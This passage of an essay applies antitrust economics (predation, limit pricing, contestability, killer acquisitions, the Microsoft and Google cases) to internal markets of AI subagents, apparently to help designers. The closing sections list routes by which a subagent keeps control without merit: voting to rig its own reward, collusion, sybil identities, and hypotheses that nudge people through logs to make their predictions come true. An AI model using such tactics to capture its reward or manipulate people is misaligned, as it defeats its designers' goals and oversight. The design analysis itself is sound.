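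The same arithmetic applies when two subagents compete for a state. A subagent's worth here is the reward plus the resale price, less the cost of acting. If the incumbent is worth 10 a round and the next best subagent is worth 8, the incumbent pays about 8 and earns 2. If a newcomer also worth 10 arrives, the two bid the price up to 10 and neither earns anything. The incumbent would lose 2 a round and the newcomer would gain nothing, so the newcomer wouldn't spend anything to enter. A newcomer worth 11 would gain 1 a round, and only one worth more than 12 would gain more than the incumbent would lose. Since an equal rival has no incentive to enter, the designer has to supply clones.

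Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, limits the argument by tracing the result to an assumption that nobody can transfer a patent once it is granted. If owners can sell, the more efficient developer always wins the race. A bucket brigade lets subagents sell states but not the right to compete for them. If it did allow such side deals, a newcomer worth 12 could pay the incumbent to stop bidding, win at about 8, and have 4 a round to split with the incumbent. The better subagent would act, but the state would sell for about 8 instead of the 10 that competition would have brought, and the subagents upstream would learn to undervalue it.

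Reinganum, in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly*, points to a different assumption, that invention is deterministic and whoever spends more is sure to win. When discovery is partly luck, extra spending by the incumbent also makes the new product replace its existing profits sooner, so it has a reason to spend less than a newcomer with no profits to replace.

It also matters whether experience builds up. According to *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, if past research doesn't affect a firm's present chance of discovery, nobody can pull ahead and everyone competes hard. In some deterministic models where research does accumulate, an arbitrarily small lead lets the leader behave like a monopolist and still preempt its rival. Subagents that improve with each win are closer to the second case, because each auction the incumbent wins also keeps its rival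 from gaining that experience.

### Running the newcomer out of credits

McGee assumed that lenders would support an efficient firm through a price war. *A Theory of Predation Based on Agency Problems in Financial Contracting* (Bolton and Scharfstein, 1990) explains why they might not. Investors often can't tell whether poor results come from bad luck or bad management, so they threaten to stop funding any firm that does badly. This disciplines managers, but it also gives rivals a reason to make the firm do badly. Unconditional funding would remove both that incentive and the discipline. The best contract therefore accepts some risk of predation in exchange for some control over managers.

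The designer of an internal market makes this choice when setting its bankruptcy rule. The Hayek machine removed any subagent whose money fell below its starting sum, so a rival could permanently eliminate a newcomer by causing it a small loss on its first trade. A more generous rule would protect newcomers from such attacks, but it would also keep bad ones in the market longer.

A rival's limited wealth raises p in the inequality. A rival with unlimited funds can outlast any fight that costs it less than entry is worth, but one with 6 credits leaves after losing all 6. An incumbent that knows this limit can work out in advance how long the fight will last.

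### When a newcomer can come and go freely

William Baumol, John Panzar and Robert Willig developed the main theory of markets in which sacrificing now to keep control doesn't pay. Baumol (1982), in *Contestable Markets*, defines a perfectly contestable market as one with free entry and costless exit. Free entry means a newcomer has no disadvantage in technique or quality and can judge its prospects by the prices incumbents charge before it enters. Costless exit means it can recover whatever it spent on entering. If a monopolist in such a market earns any excess profit, an outsider can slightly undercut it, collect the gain "before prices change", and leave.

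Even a single incumbent then earns no more than a normal return and can't afford waste. Predatory pricing becomes useless, because a firm selling below cost today could never recover the loss later. With two sellers, prices have to equal the cost of one more unit. This resembles the result for cloned markets, where one equal rival is enough to leave the best subagent with no profit.

Baumol treats perfect contestability as a benchmark that real markets rarely if ever reach. The theory depends heavily on sunk costs, which a firm can't recover when it leaves, and on how quickly the incumbent responds. Suppose an incumbent worth 10 has been paying 8. A newcomer worth 10 bids 8.50 and earns 1.50 before the incumbent raises its bid in the next auction. Entry was worthwhile if it cost nothing. But if the newcomer sank 3 into entering, it would need at least two such rounds to break even, and it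 gets only one before the incumbent responds.

Internal markets thus meet some of the conditions unusually well and others badly. A subagent that already has the necessary skill can enter by bidding and leave by stopping. But the incumbent can respond at the next auction, and a subagent that has to learn on the job faces a sunk cost. It also starts with worse technique than the incumbent, which the definition of free entry rules out.

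Making entry as easy as possible is not always best for the system. Baumol warns that where durable equipment is cheaper to build on a large scale, a contestable market can perform well in each period but badly over time. Rivals may displace the cheapest producer even though replacing it wastes resources.

### Plans that benefit everyone

The strongest reason to expect competition to make subagents myopic is free riding. Suppose a newcomer threatens three incumbents, and driving it out would cost 6 and bring each incumbent a gain of 4. The group would gain 12 in total, but an incumbent that paid the 6 alone would lose 2, so each waits for another to do it. In general, a plan that costs C and brings each of n subagents a gain of g benefits the group if ng is greater than C, but it benefits a subagent that pays the full cost only if g is greater than C.

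Auctions can make free riding more severe, because they don't guarantee the funder even an equal share of the gain. Capable rivals bid up the price of the improved state until its seller gets the whole gain. When a plan's gain comes several auctions later, that seller is seldom the subagent that funded the plan.

Economists have applied the same reasoning to groups of firms. Bolton and colleagues report that American courts doubted whether several firms could share the cost of a predatory campaign without some of them cheating. In *Oligopoly Limit Pricing*, Bagwell and Ramey (1991) extended the limit-pricing model to several incumbents that all know the industry's costs. A newcomer can see each incumbent's price. The incumbents cannot coordinate to deceive it, so in equilibrium none of them distorts its price.

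Free riding protects the market only if the gain from one subagent's sacrifice is shared with others. The gain isn't shared when one subagent has a skill that the others lack, or when a single incumbent holds the whole position that the newcomer threatens. The protection can also fail if several subagents act as one. Two clones trained on their combined profits would have no reason to bid against each other, and together they would have the same interest in keeping others out as a single incumbent.

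### An incumbent worth 10 and a newcomer that could be worth 12

A small first-price market combines these pieces. The incumbent is worth 10 a round. An entrant is worth 8 until it has won three rounds, and 12 after that because of what it has learned. Its wealth is 6. Each round's income goes toward the bid first, so a subagent can bid more than it holds and needs wealth only to cover losses. A subagent whose wealth reaches zero may stay but can't take a loss. The incumbent knows the entrant's wealth and wins ties.

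The entrant would lose money while it learns. If it wins at a price of 10 and is worth 8, it loses 2 a round. Its wealth of 6 covers exactly three such rounds, so it can bid up to 10. Once trained, it could keep winning at just over 10 and earn almost 2 a round, recovering its losses in about three more rounds. The system as a whole would also gain, because it would give up 2 a round for the three rounds of learning and then gain 2 in every later round.

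The incumbent has to bid 10 to keep the entrant out, and at that bid it makes no profit. It would also earn nothing if it gave way, so blocking brings it no advantage. It cannot recoup anything later either, because the entrant loses nothing by waiting and can come back with the same bid in every round.

Suppose the designer charges idle subagents a rent of 1 credit a round, perhaps to clear out programs that never do anything. Each round of waiting then reduces the entrant's wealth by 1 credit and the highest bid it can sustain for three rounds by a third of a credit.

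| Round | Entrant's wealth | Its highest affordable bid | Incumbent's profit | Shortfall from 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 10.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 5 | 9.67 | 0.33 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 4 | 9.33 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 3 | 9.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 2 | 8.67 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 1 | 8.33 | 1.67 | 0.33 |
| 7 | 0 | 8.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 |

After six rounds the entrant can bid no more than 8. By then the incumbent has earned 5, which is 7 less than the 12 it would have earned against a rival that never bid above 8. From then on it earns 2 a round, which makes up the 7 within four rounds. Giving way would have earned it nothing, so blocking is the better choice from the second round onward.

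The incumbent takes no loss in any round, so a designer who looked only for loss-making bids would find nothing wrong. A myopic incumbent could place the same bids, because each one leaves it at least as well off as losing that auction would. The rent keeps the entrant out even if no subagent plans to exclude it.

A myopic entrant would fare even worse. It puts no value on what it would learn, so it would never bid above 8, and the incumbent would earn 2 from the first round. Enforcing myopia on every subagent would prevent costly campaigns against newcomers, but it would also stop newcomers from paying for their own training.

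Adding a clone of the incumbent doesn't solve the problem either. With two subagents worth 10, the price stays at 10 with or without the entrant. The incumbent therefore gains nothing from keeping the entrant out, and free riding removes any motive to try. But the entrant still has to pay 10 for three rounds, which it can't afford after being charged rent once.

Three subsidized trial wins would remove this obstacle. The designer gives the entrant control for three rounds at a price of 10 and covers its loss of 2 each time, for a total of 6 credits. Control is then worth 12 to the entrant, so it can bid up to 12 without drawing on its wealth. To block it, the incumbent would have to pay 12 for control that is worth only 10 to it, losing 2 every round. The entrant could keep bidding 12 even with no wealth left, so the incumbent's losses would never end and blocking would no longer make sense.

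This changes if the market deletes subagents whose wealth reaches zero. The incumbent could then bid 12 for six rounds, losing 12 in total, while rent used up the entrant's 6 credits. Once the entrant was deleted, the best remaining rival would be a subagent worth 8, and the incumbent would again earn 2 a round. The initial loss is worth taking if δ⁶ is greater than one half, which requires δ above about 0.89. Unlike the blocking in the table, this bidding is a real sacrifice that only a far-sighted incumbent would make. A designer who offers trials should therefore also check whether rent or deletion could cancel their effect.

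The designer also can't know in advance which newcomers will improve. Each trial reduces the system's total output by 6, whether or not the newcomer learns anything. If one newcomer in ten reaches 12 and the rest stay at 8, finding it takes about ten trials and loses about 60 in output. Its extra 2 a round then takes another 30 rounds to make up that loss.

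## What antitrust evidence shows about incumbents and entry

A designer can calculate when an incumbent would gain by keeping rivals out, but not how often real incumbents do it or which method they choose. The best evidence comes from industries where researchers could observe a threat of entry before the entry itself, or read what incumbents wrote to one another about a newcomer. Court cases provide further evidence, although judges apply a stricter test than economists do. Each method of keeping rivals out worked only under certain conditions, some of which also hold in an internal market.

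### Cutting prices before a rival arrives

When Southwest Airlines, a low-fare American carrier, opened at a new airport, it often flew to only some of the other cities in its network, and the remaining routes became likely targets for later expansion. Goolsbee and Syverson (2008), in *How Do Incumbents Respond to the Threat of Entry?*, used this delay to separate the threat of entry from entry itself. In any given quarter, Southwest had about a 0.25% chance of starting service on a route if it already operated at one end, and an 18.5% chance if it operated at both.

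They used a 10% sample of domestic tickets from 1993 to 2004 to follow seven major airlines on 704 threatened routes, 533 of which Southwest had entered by the end of the period. By the time Southwest was operating at both ends of a route, the incumbents' average fare there was 17% lower than it had been two to three years earlier. On routes that Southwest still hadn't entered three or more quarters later, it was 24% lower, although Southwest may have put off entering the routes where fares had fallen most. Once Southwest flew a route, the drop eventually reached 29%. More than half of Southwest's effect on fares therefore came before it began flying the route.

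Falling costs at the airports explain little of this. When Goolsbee and Syverson controlled for what the same airlines charged to fly from the same airports to cities Southwest did not serve, the estimated drop in fares shrank from 17% to 15%. The cuts were also narrow. When Southwest threatened a route from Chicago's Midway airport, for example, incumbents didn't cut fares on the matching route from O'Hare, the city's main airport.

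The airlines' reason for cutting fares is less clear. An incumbent that hopes to deter a rival has no reason to cut fares early on a route the rival is certain to enter. On 223 other routes, Southwest announced its service in advance and began flying as soon as it opened at the second airport. Fares on those routes didn't fall significantly until the service started, which suggests that the early cuts elsewhere were meant to deter entry. But the estimates are too imprecise to rule out equal early cuts on both kinds of route. The airlines may instead have expected Southwest to come and wanted to win the loyalty of business travelers first. Goolsbee and Syverson found little evidence that incumbents deter entry by adding capacity. The number of seats and flights did not rise significantly, and planes flew fuller.

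Gedge and colleagues suggest that signaling explains the price cuts. In 2020, they calibrated their limit-pricing model to airline markets, and it predicted a pattern of cuts across routes similar to the one in the data. Signaling could therefore produce such cuts, but loyalty remains a possible explanation.

The fare cuts also show that these routes were not perfectly contestable in Baumol's sense. If they had been, fares would already have been as low as costs allowed, and Southwest's arrival at a second airport would not have lowered them.

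The incumbents could react early because Southwest's network showed them which routes were at risk. Subagents in an internal market can also foresee entry if they can read the record of past auctions, because a subagent that has begun to win in similar states is likely to enter the next one. A designer can prevent this by hiding the record. To help the incumbents, early fare cuts also had to affect something that would outlast them, such as passengers' loyalty or Southwest's view of the incumbent's costs. Loyalty plays no part in an auction that always sells to the highest bidder, but a high bid can still mislead a newcomer about how good the incumbent is.

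### Making a market less attractive

When a drug's patent expires, other companies may sell generic copies. Ellison and Ellison (2011) studied 63 drugs that lost protection in the United States between 1986 and 1992, and looked for deterrence by comparing markets of different sizes. Incumbents have no reason to deter entry in very small markets, where nobody will enter anyway, or in very large ones, where they can't keep rivals out. If incumbents try to deter entry, their behavior should look unusual in markets of intermediate size, where entry is uncertain.

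They expected incumbents to advertise less before their patents expired. Advertising a branded drug raises demand for the chemical compound, and pharmacists often fill the resulting prescriptions with a generic. An incumbent that advertises less before its patent expires sells less, but it also leaves a smaller market for a generic company to enter.

The table groups the drugs by revenue. It counts sales visits to doctors at a cost of $10 a minute, the figure Ellison and Ellison assumed.

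| Revenue group | Average yearly revenue | Share facing generics within three years | Sales visits, % of revenue | Journal advertising, % of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | $0.9 million | 0% | 5.1 | 1.1 |
| Second | $7.6 million | 43% | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Middle | $22.2 million | 86% | 5.5 | 1.1 |
| Fourth | $52.3 million | 80% | 8.4 | 2.4 |
| Highest | $127.4 million | 92% | 4.2 | 1.8 |

Both kinds of advertising are lowest in the second group, the only one in which entry was about as likely as not. Nine drugs in that group were promoted through sales visits, and visits rose relative to revenue for only one of them in the last year before expiry. In the other groups, the share was a third to a half.

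The statistical support is weak. Of two formal tests on the level of sales visits, one found a significant departure from a steady trend at the 5% level and the other did not. The change in the last year was not significant on either test. Ellison and Ellison also looked at prices and at the number of forms in which companies sold each drug, and found no convincing sign of deterrence in either. They point out that they ran many tests and got few significant results. The pattern fits deterrence, but it is far from showing that drug makers practice it.

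This method works only if a newcomer pays a fixed cost to enter and first checks whether the market is worth entering. Like a reputation for fighting, it could discourage a language model that reads past results, but not the Hayek machine's random newcomers. It could also mislead a designer who sends new subagents only to the states that earn most. In either case, an incumbent could protect a modest position by earning slightly less than the position allows.

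### Fighting newcomers with little money

Around 1900, British shipping lines openly ran cartels, known as conferences, that set the rates and sailing schedules on a route. No law stopped them from driving out a newcomer. *Entry and Predation* (Scott Morton, 1996) examines 47 attempts between 1879 and 1929 to enter three shipping markets, between Britain and South Africa, India and the Far East. The conferences started a price war in 14 cases. A typical war lasted three months and halved the rates to the ports the newcomer served. Six of the 14 newcomers left, and the other eight joined the cartel.

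The conferences mostly waged price wars against weaker entrants. Lines less than five years old, which had usually had little time to build up cash, were about 36% more likely to face one. Lines with larger fleets and lines that entered while trade on the route was growing, when a war would have cost the conference more profit, were less likely to face one. Government subsidies and long-term cargo contracts made no measurable difference. Podolny and Scott Morton (1999), in *Social Status, Entry and Predation*, later found that the conferences were 40% less likely to prey on newcomers whose owners had high social status.

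These results fit the theory that a rich incumbent fights to exhaust a poorer rival's funds. They don't support the theory that a cartel fights to maintain a reputation, because a war was no more likely when many years had passed since the last one. But we would see the same pattern if a cartel's reputation was already secure before 1879 and never faded.

Scott Morton reports evidence that the supply added by a newcomer's ships was not the only reason rates fell. Rates sometimes recovered a few weeks after a newcomer arrived, although nobody had left. In other cases they returned to exactly their old level when the conference admitted the newcomer. Members of one conference also wrote to each other about "punishing" a rival named Strick by forcing him to accept unprofitable rates.

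The conferences overcame the free riding that should make such campaigns difficult for a group. Members compensated one another directly for the cost of fighting. Some also pooled their income, with each line typically paying half its freight revenue into a common fund and drawing out an agreed share. The deferred rebate was another obstacle for newcomers. A conference returned about 10% of a customer's freight bill for six months, but only if the customer used no other line during those months and the next six to nine. A customer who switched could therefore lose a tenth of a year's freight.

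In Scott Morton's model, price wars happen only when neither side knows exactly how strong the newcomer is. If both sides knew, strong newcomers would enter without a fight and weak ones would stay away. Many internal markets record every subagent's wealth. Publishing that record would make bidding wars rarer, but mainly because poor newcomers would give up sooner. The other condition, that newcomers have less money than incumbents, is even more common in internal markets than it was in shipping. A new subagent usually starts with a fixed sum, while an older one has had time to earn more. Free riding is harder to overcome, unless the designer lets subagents make side payments or trains several of them on shared profit.

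### Why courts and economists disagree

American courts have made predatory pricing hard to prove. The leading case is *Brooke Group v. Brown & Williamson* (1993). Liggett, a small cigarette maker owned by Brooke Group, had built a business in cheap generic cigarettes. Brown & Williamson introduced its own generics and undercut Liggett through rebates to wholesalers. Liggett argued that its rival was selling at a loss to force up the price of generics, which were taking sales from the established brands.

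The Supreme Court required a plaintiff to prove that the defendant had priced below an appropriate measure of its costs and had a realistic prospect of recouping its losses. The Court accepted that a jury could find prices below cost for 18 months, but ruled against Liggett on recoupment. Brown & Williamson had only about 12% of the cigarette market, so to earn back its losses it would have needed the other large cigarette makers to keep their prices high without any agreement to do so.

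The recoupment requirement resembles the inequality in the previous section, but that inequality can hold even if the price stays above cost. A firm that earns 3 a round when it shares a market, and cuts its price until it earns 1, gives up 2 a round without making a loss. If the rival leaves, the firm may gain far more than it gave up, yet it would pass the Court's test.

An airline case shows how much depends on the measure of cost. In the mid-1990s, American Airlines responded to several low-fare carriers at its Dallas–Fort Worth hub by matching their fares and adding flights. After a rival left, American generally raised fares and cut service again. The Justice Department argued that the extra flights had cost American more than they earned. In *United States v. AMR* (2003), named after American's parent company, a federal appeals court rejected the department's calculations. The court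 thought they came close to testing whether American had maximized its profit, which the law does not require.

*Spirit Airlines v. Northwest Airlines* (2005) had the opposite outcome. Spirit had started a few cheap flights from Detroit, Northwest's hub, to Boston and Philadelphia. Northwest cut its fares sharply and added seats, Spirit left both routes within months, and Northwest raised its fares again. Northwest said its revenue from all passengers on these routes covered its costs. Spirit's experts replied that this was not true for leisure travelers, the group Spirit was competing for. Another federal appeals court held that a jury could treat leisure travelers as a separate market. It added that deep price cuts combined with a large increase in capacity might harm competition even if fares stayed above cost.

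People disagree about how common predation is partly because they define it differently. Scott Morton counts a price as predatory if the firm lowered it because it wanted a rival to leave. By that definition, shipping lines could prey on a rival without charging less than the cost of carrying one more crate, since that cost is very low on a half-empty ship. Courts use a narrower definition to avoid mistaking ordinary competition for predation. That mistake punishes a firm for charging low prices and may make other firms hesitate to cut theirs.

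The two groups also look at different evidence. Judges see disputes that somebody chose to bring, and firms now know that a memo about driving out a rival could be used against them. Economists have often studied periods when predation carried less legal risk. Besides the shipping cartels, Scott Morton cites studies of the American sugar and tobacco trusts and of Southern Bell, a telephone company that priced below cost in areas with competing networks. By 1913 Southern Bell had driven out or merged with most of its rivals. These studies show that firms can succeed at predation, but not how often modern firms do.

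The legal test would miss too much for a designer's purposes. In the previous section's worked example, the incumbent kept out a promising entrant without ever bidding more than control was worth to it, so it never priced below cost. But a designer can measure each subagent's costs and income exactly, which removes most of what the airlines argued about in court. The designer still has to estimate how much the subagent would have earned without trying to exclude anyone.

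### Controlling how customers reach a rival

An incumbent doesn't need to charge a low price if it can make a rival hard to reach. In *United States v. Microsoft* (2001), a federal appeals court considered how Microsoft had protected Windows, which ran on more than 95% of Intel-compatible personal computers. Most software worked only on Windows, so few people wanted another operating system. The Netscape browser and the Java programming language threatened this advantage because developers might use them to write programs that ran on any system.

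Microsoft's license terms stopped computer makers from removing the icon for Microsoft's browser or promoting a rival in its place. Microsoft also gave internet providers a prominent place on the Windows desktop in return for promoting its browser almost exclusively. The court found that these and other practices unlawfully maintained Microsoft's monopoly, although it overturned an order to split the company in two. It did not require proof that Netscape or Java would have become a serious competitor to Windows. Requiring that proof would let a monopolist escape liability by acting against a rival before anyone could tell how it would develop.

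Microsoft did not need to price below cost. It gave up little by imposing the restrictions, because computer makers had to accept its terms to get Windows, and it already controlled space on the desktop.

In August 2024, the federal judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had unlawfully maintained a monopoly in search. Google handled about 90% of American searches, and close to 95% on mobile devices. It paid Apple, phone makers, mobile networks and browser companies to make its search engine the default, and about half of American searches went through those defaults. The payments came to $26.3 billion in 2021, almost four times all of Google's other search-specific costs combined.

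The contracts protected Google partly by keeping user data from its rivals. A search engine improves with data on what people type and which results they choose. Google received about nine times as many queries a day as all its rivals combined, so a rival without access to users also lacked the data to improve. Likewise, an incumbent subagent that improves with each task it wins may be the best available partly because it has kept others from getting the experience they need to improve.

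In his September 2025 remedies ruling, Mehta barred Google from making exclusive contracts for its search engine, its Chrome browser or its AI assistant. He also ordered it to give qualified competitors some of its search index and some data on how users interact with results. He didn't make Google sell Chrome, and he let it continue to pay for default placement, in part because a ban on payments might hurt the companies that receive them. Competition from AI chatbots also influenced the decision. A further order in December 2025 limited default contracts to one year.

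Both sides appealed. MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reports that antitrust enforcers asked the appeals court in July to uphold the finding of monopoly but to stop Google from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others. Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default* quotes state enforcers' argument that Google otherwise stays "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct". Google wants the court to overturn the whole finding and argues that competition on the merits never breaks antitrust law, according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026).

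The appeal was still pending in early October 2026. Google and the Justice Department had jointly asked for a hearing as soon as December 9, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. The two sides also disagree about what the existing order requires. Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* covers Google's complaint that the enforcers want measures beyond what the trial court intended.

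The Microsoft and Google cases depended on an intermediary between customers and rival firms that could favor one of those firms. An auction open to every eligible subagent has no such intermediary at first, but one can arise if a subagent influences which others are eligible to bid, or if later subagents can read only the format in which the incumbent leaves its work. The states' argument about buying future defaults applies more directly, because wealth from past control also helps a subagent pay for future control. Data sharing is easier for a designer to arrange than for a court, because the designer already holds the record of what the incumbent saw and did and can train newcomers on it without anyone's permission.

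### Buying a rival and closing it

An incumbent can also buy a potential competitor and shut it down. In *Killer Acquisitions* (2021), Colleen Cunningham, Florian Ederer and Song Ma used data on more than 16,000 drug projects to study what happened to a project when the company that bought its developer already had, or was developing, a drug that treated the same kind of illness in the same way.

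Companies continued to develop 13.4% of the acquired projects that overlapped with their own, a rate 23.4% lower than the 17.5% for acquired projects that did not overlap. The gap was larger when the buyer had more to lose from a new rival, either because it faced little competition or because its own patent was far from expiring. Companies also made unusually many purchases of overlapping projects just below the size at which American law requires them to notify the antitrust agencies.

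The researchers estimated how many purchases were meant to end a project by assuming that overlapping projects would otherwise have continued as often as the rest. On that assumption, 23.4% of the overlapping purchases were "killer acquisitions", or about 5.3% of all purchases, since a little under a quarter overlapped. A different assumption raised that share to 7.4%.

That assumption can be challenged, because a company with two similar drugs in development has good reason to drop one even if it faces no threat, since running both duplicates work. If so, the estimate is too high. Duplication is a weaker explanation for the link with weak competition and long patents, though that link doesn't prove what any particular buyer intended. The prospect of selling out also encourages people to start new companies, so a ban on such purchases could reduce entry as well as protect it. Abandoned projects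 are easy to spot in drug development because it has clear stages. A software company that buys a rival may close the rival's product but keep using its engineers and code, so the percentages may not apply to other industries.

The method works because the owner of a company can sell it, and the buyer then decides what happens to the project. Most internal markets don't meet this condition, since subagents buy and sell states but not one another. The Hayek machine came slightly closer because a parent received about a tenth of its children's profits, which gave it a small stake in their success but no power to stop them from bidding. A market that let subagents merge, or pay one another not to bid, would fully meet the condition.

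### Rivals that never appear

Scott Morton notes that nobody can observe the shipping lines that considered entering and stayed away. If the conferences had scared off a hundred weak lines before those lines bought ships, the record would still contain 47 entries and 14 price wars. The share of entrants that met a price war, about 30%, therefore measures how the conferences treated lines that entered, not how well they protected their markets.

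The other studies only partly avoid this problem. Southwest's network showed which routes it might enter, whether or not it did, but this evidence covers only one well-known rival that was difficult to discourage. Smaller airlines may have reacted differently to the same fare cuts. In the drug study, 26 of the 63 drugs faced no generic competition within three years. Most of those markets were probably too small to attract generic makers, so the lack of entry doesn't prove deterrence. Court cases leave out rivals that never became large enough to sue.

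This bias therefore makes the record most complete for price wars, which happen when deterrence has failed, and least complete for methods that stop rivals from trying. A designer who copied the literature's emphasis would watch for aggressive bidding and could overlook a state for which only the incumbent has bid in months. The lack of rival bids may mean that rivals are deterred, or that the incumbent is simply better.

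### From cheap methods to costly ones

The studies measure costs differently, so any ranking of the methods is partly a judgment. The table starts with the method that costs the incumbent least.

| Method | What the incumbent gives up | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Restricting access, as Microsoft did | Very little, since it uses control it already has | It must control how customers reach rivals |
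| Letting a market shrink | Some sales, partly offset by lower spending | It can work only where entry is in doubt |
| Paying for loyalty or exclusivity | A share of revenue from the customers it keeps | Customers must be able to commit themselves |
| Buying the rival | One payment, at least as large as the rival expects to earn alone | The owner must be willing and able to sell |
| Cutting prices early | Some profit on every sale while the threat lasts | Rivals may come anyway |
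| Fighting a price war | Large losses of income for weeks or months | The rival may survive |

Price wars come last because they were expensive and often failed. Halving rates for three months costs an eighth of a year's revenue on the affected trade if volume stays the same. Only six of the 14 wars drove the newcomer out, so the conferences gave up about 29% of a year's revenue for each success. Even a failed war may have benefited them by persuading the newcomer to accept a smaller share of the market.

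Early price cuts are a less certain case. When Southwest opened at the second airport, fares were 17% lower but passenger numbers were an estimated 22% higher, so revenue hardly changed. On routes that Southwest still had not entered three or more quarters later, revenue was about 10% lower by the same calculation. The passenger figures are very imprecise, and a full plane costs slightly more to fly than a half-empty one. Even so, an early cut may cost an airline far less than the drop in fares suggests.

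Paying for exclusivity ranks as fairly cheap despite the enormous sums, as Google's payments show. Google paid its partners a share of the revenue from searches that reached it through them, so it never had to take a loss first and hope to recoup it later. A buyout requires the money in advance but removes the rival for good, whereas a price cut has to continue for as long as the rival might enter.

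The ranking of these methods by cost changes in an internal market. Subagents can't buy rivals or pay for exclusivity if they can't make contracts with one another. Restricting access remains cheap wherever a subagent can affect who is eligible to bid. A price war is the most expensive method for a shipping cartel, but it can be one of the cheapest for a subagent if a single small loss is enough to get a newcomer deleted.

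## Finding the ways a subagent can keep control without being better

Firms keep rivals out mainly through prices, contracts and purchases. A subagent usually can't sign a contract or buy a competitor, but an internal market gives it other ways to keep rivals out that firms lack. For example, it may use its wealth to influence what counts as success, or return under a new name after failing. A designer can check for seven ways a subagent could keep control without being better.

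| Route | How it keeps control | Best reply |
|---|---|---|
| Buying influence over the goal | A rich subagent votes for rewards that only it can earn | Keep the reward outside the market |
| Spoiling rivals' records | It causes events that rivals predict badly, or leaves states in which they lose money | Score subagents on tasks that none of them could influence |
| Starving rivals of experience | Rivals that never win never learn what they could earn | Pay for enough trials, and share past records |
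| Investing across episodes | Selection favors subagents that improve their own later episodes | Move subagents between copies of the environment |
| Forming a coalition | Members cover one another's losses | Count wealth by group, and bar side payments |
| Colluding without an agreement | Bidders learn to settle on low bids | Force exploration, and compare prices with results |
| Posing as several subagents | A failed subagent returns with a clean record and new credits | Tie records and funding to lineage |

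### Wealth that buys a say in the goal

In the Hayek machine, rewards come from the environment, and no subagent can change what earns them. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, has sketched a model of a rational agent in which the subagents, which he calls traders, also decide what the agent values. The traders take part in three institutions at once.

- **A prediction market.** Traders bet on what the agent will observe.
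- **An action auction.** Traders bid to control the agent's actions for a certain number of steps.
- **A value election.** Traders spend money to vote on which actions earn reward and which states count as valuable.

Traders earn money by predicting accurately and by taking actions that bring reward or raise the agent's expected future value. They spend it on bids, votes and computation. Traders that do similar computations can save money by merging. Because votes cost money, the traders that have predicted or acted most successfully have the most influence over the agent's values. Ngo offers this as a messy toy model and credits most of its ideas to others, especially Demski and Scott Garrabrant.

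A commenter objected that a trader could grow rich, vote to make reward very easy to get, and keep collecting it. Ngo answered that other traders would notice the easy reward and bid up the price of actions until the gain disappeared. The rich trader would therefore have to reward outcomes that only it could achieve, which seemed much harder. Votes should also have diminishing returns, so that spending a hundred times as much doesn't buy a hundred times the influence. Other traders would also still earn money from prediction. The rich trader could undermine that income by steering the agent somewhere dull and predictable, but the others would vote to give that outcome a very low reward. Ngo thought this tactic would work only for a trader that already held a large share of the wealth.

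The commenter still thought that a trader with most of the money could pick an easy task, keep bidding for it and stay in charge forever, even if others could do the task equally well. The commenter saw only two real remedies, forced exploration and gifts of money to random traders. Ngo accepted that no design can rule the problem out, and compared it to people joining a cult and then looking for evidence that the cult is right.

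Who is right depends on how much the rivals can afford to bid. The rich trader never recovers what it spent on votes if a rival can bid the full value of the easy reward, but if none can, it profits and extends its lead every round. Income from prediction matters because it keeps rivals able to bid. But even full competition only removes the profit, so an incumbent that breaks even can stay in control while the agent pursues a goal of no use to its designer.

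Ngo also seems to overestimate how hard it is to find an outcome that only one trader can achieve. A trader with a rare skill can vote to reward the use of that skill, and rivals can't bid the gain away because they can't earn the reward.

A trader can get around diminishing returns by splitting its money among several identities. Ngo tentatively suggested quadratic voting, in which n votes cost n² credits, so 100 credits buy 10 votes. If the trader divides those credits equally among four identities, each spends 25 on 5 votes, and together they have 20. An equal split among k identities multiplies the votes by √k.

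The safest response is to keep the reward outside the market, as Baum did, so that subagents can compete over how to earn it but not over what it is given for.

### Spoiling rivals' records

A trader that can both bet and act can bet on an unlikely event and then cause it. Demski describes a similar problem in a Bayesian learner that is only supposed to predict. The learner gives more weight to hypotheses that have predicted well. Demski supposes that each hypothesis can also write messages in diagnostic logs, which people read and may act on.

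A hypothesis gains more weight relative to its rivals by using the logs to prompt people to do things that no other hypothesis predicts than by using them to make the world more predictable. In a more predictable world, its rivals would predict better too, so it would gain no weight relative to them. Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability it gave to what happened, so the weights of two hypotheses that start out equal might change as follows.

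| Event | Probability from hypothesis 1 | Probability from hypothesis 2 | New odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1 to 1 |
| Made easier to predict | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 to 1 |
| A surprise that hypothesis 1 arranged | 0.50 | 0.05 | 10 to 1 |

Both hypotheses predict the surprise worse than they predict an ordinary event, yet the odds move sharply toward the one that caused it. After three such surprises, the odds are 1,000 to 1 in its favor. Demski compares this to a gene that makes the air harder for everyone to breathe, but slightly less so for its carriers. Natural selection would favor that gene. The hypothesis gains weight whenever its messages happen to cause events that it alone predicts, even without any intention to manipulate anyone. Demski adds that the logs aren't essential, because predictions that feed into decisions can influence events in the same way.

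Demski's *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* is a short story about a forecasting system. According to *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World*, the system is built for accuracy but interferes with the world by making self-fulfilling prophecies and nudging events toward predictability. Rewarding a whole system for accuracy favors a world that is easy to predict. The arithmetic above gives the opposite result because it concerns parts of a system that are rewarded for beating each other, which favors events that only one part can predict.

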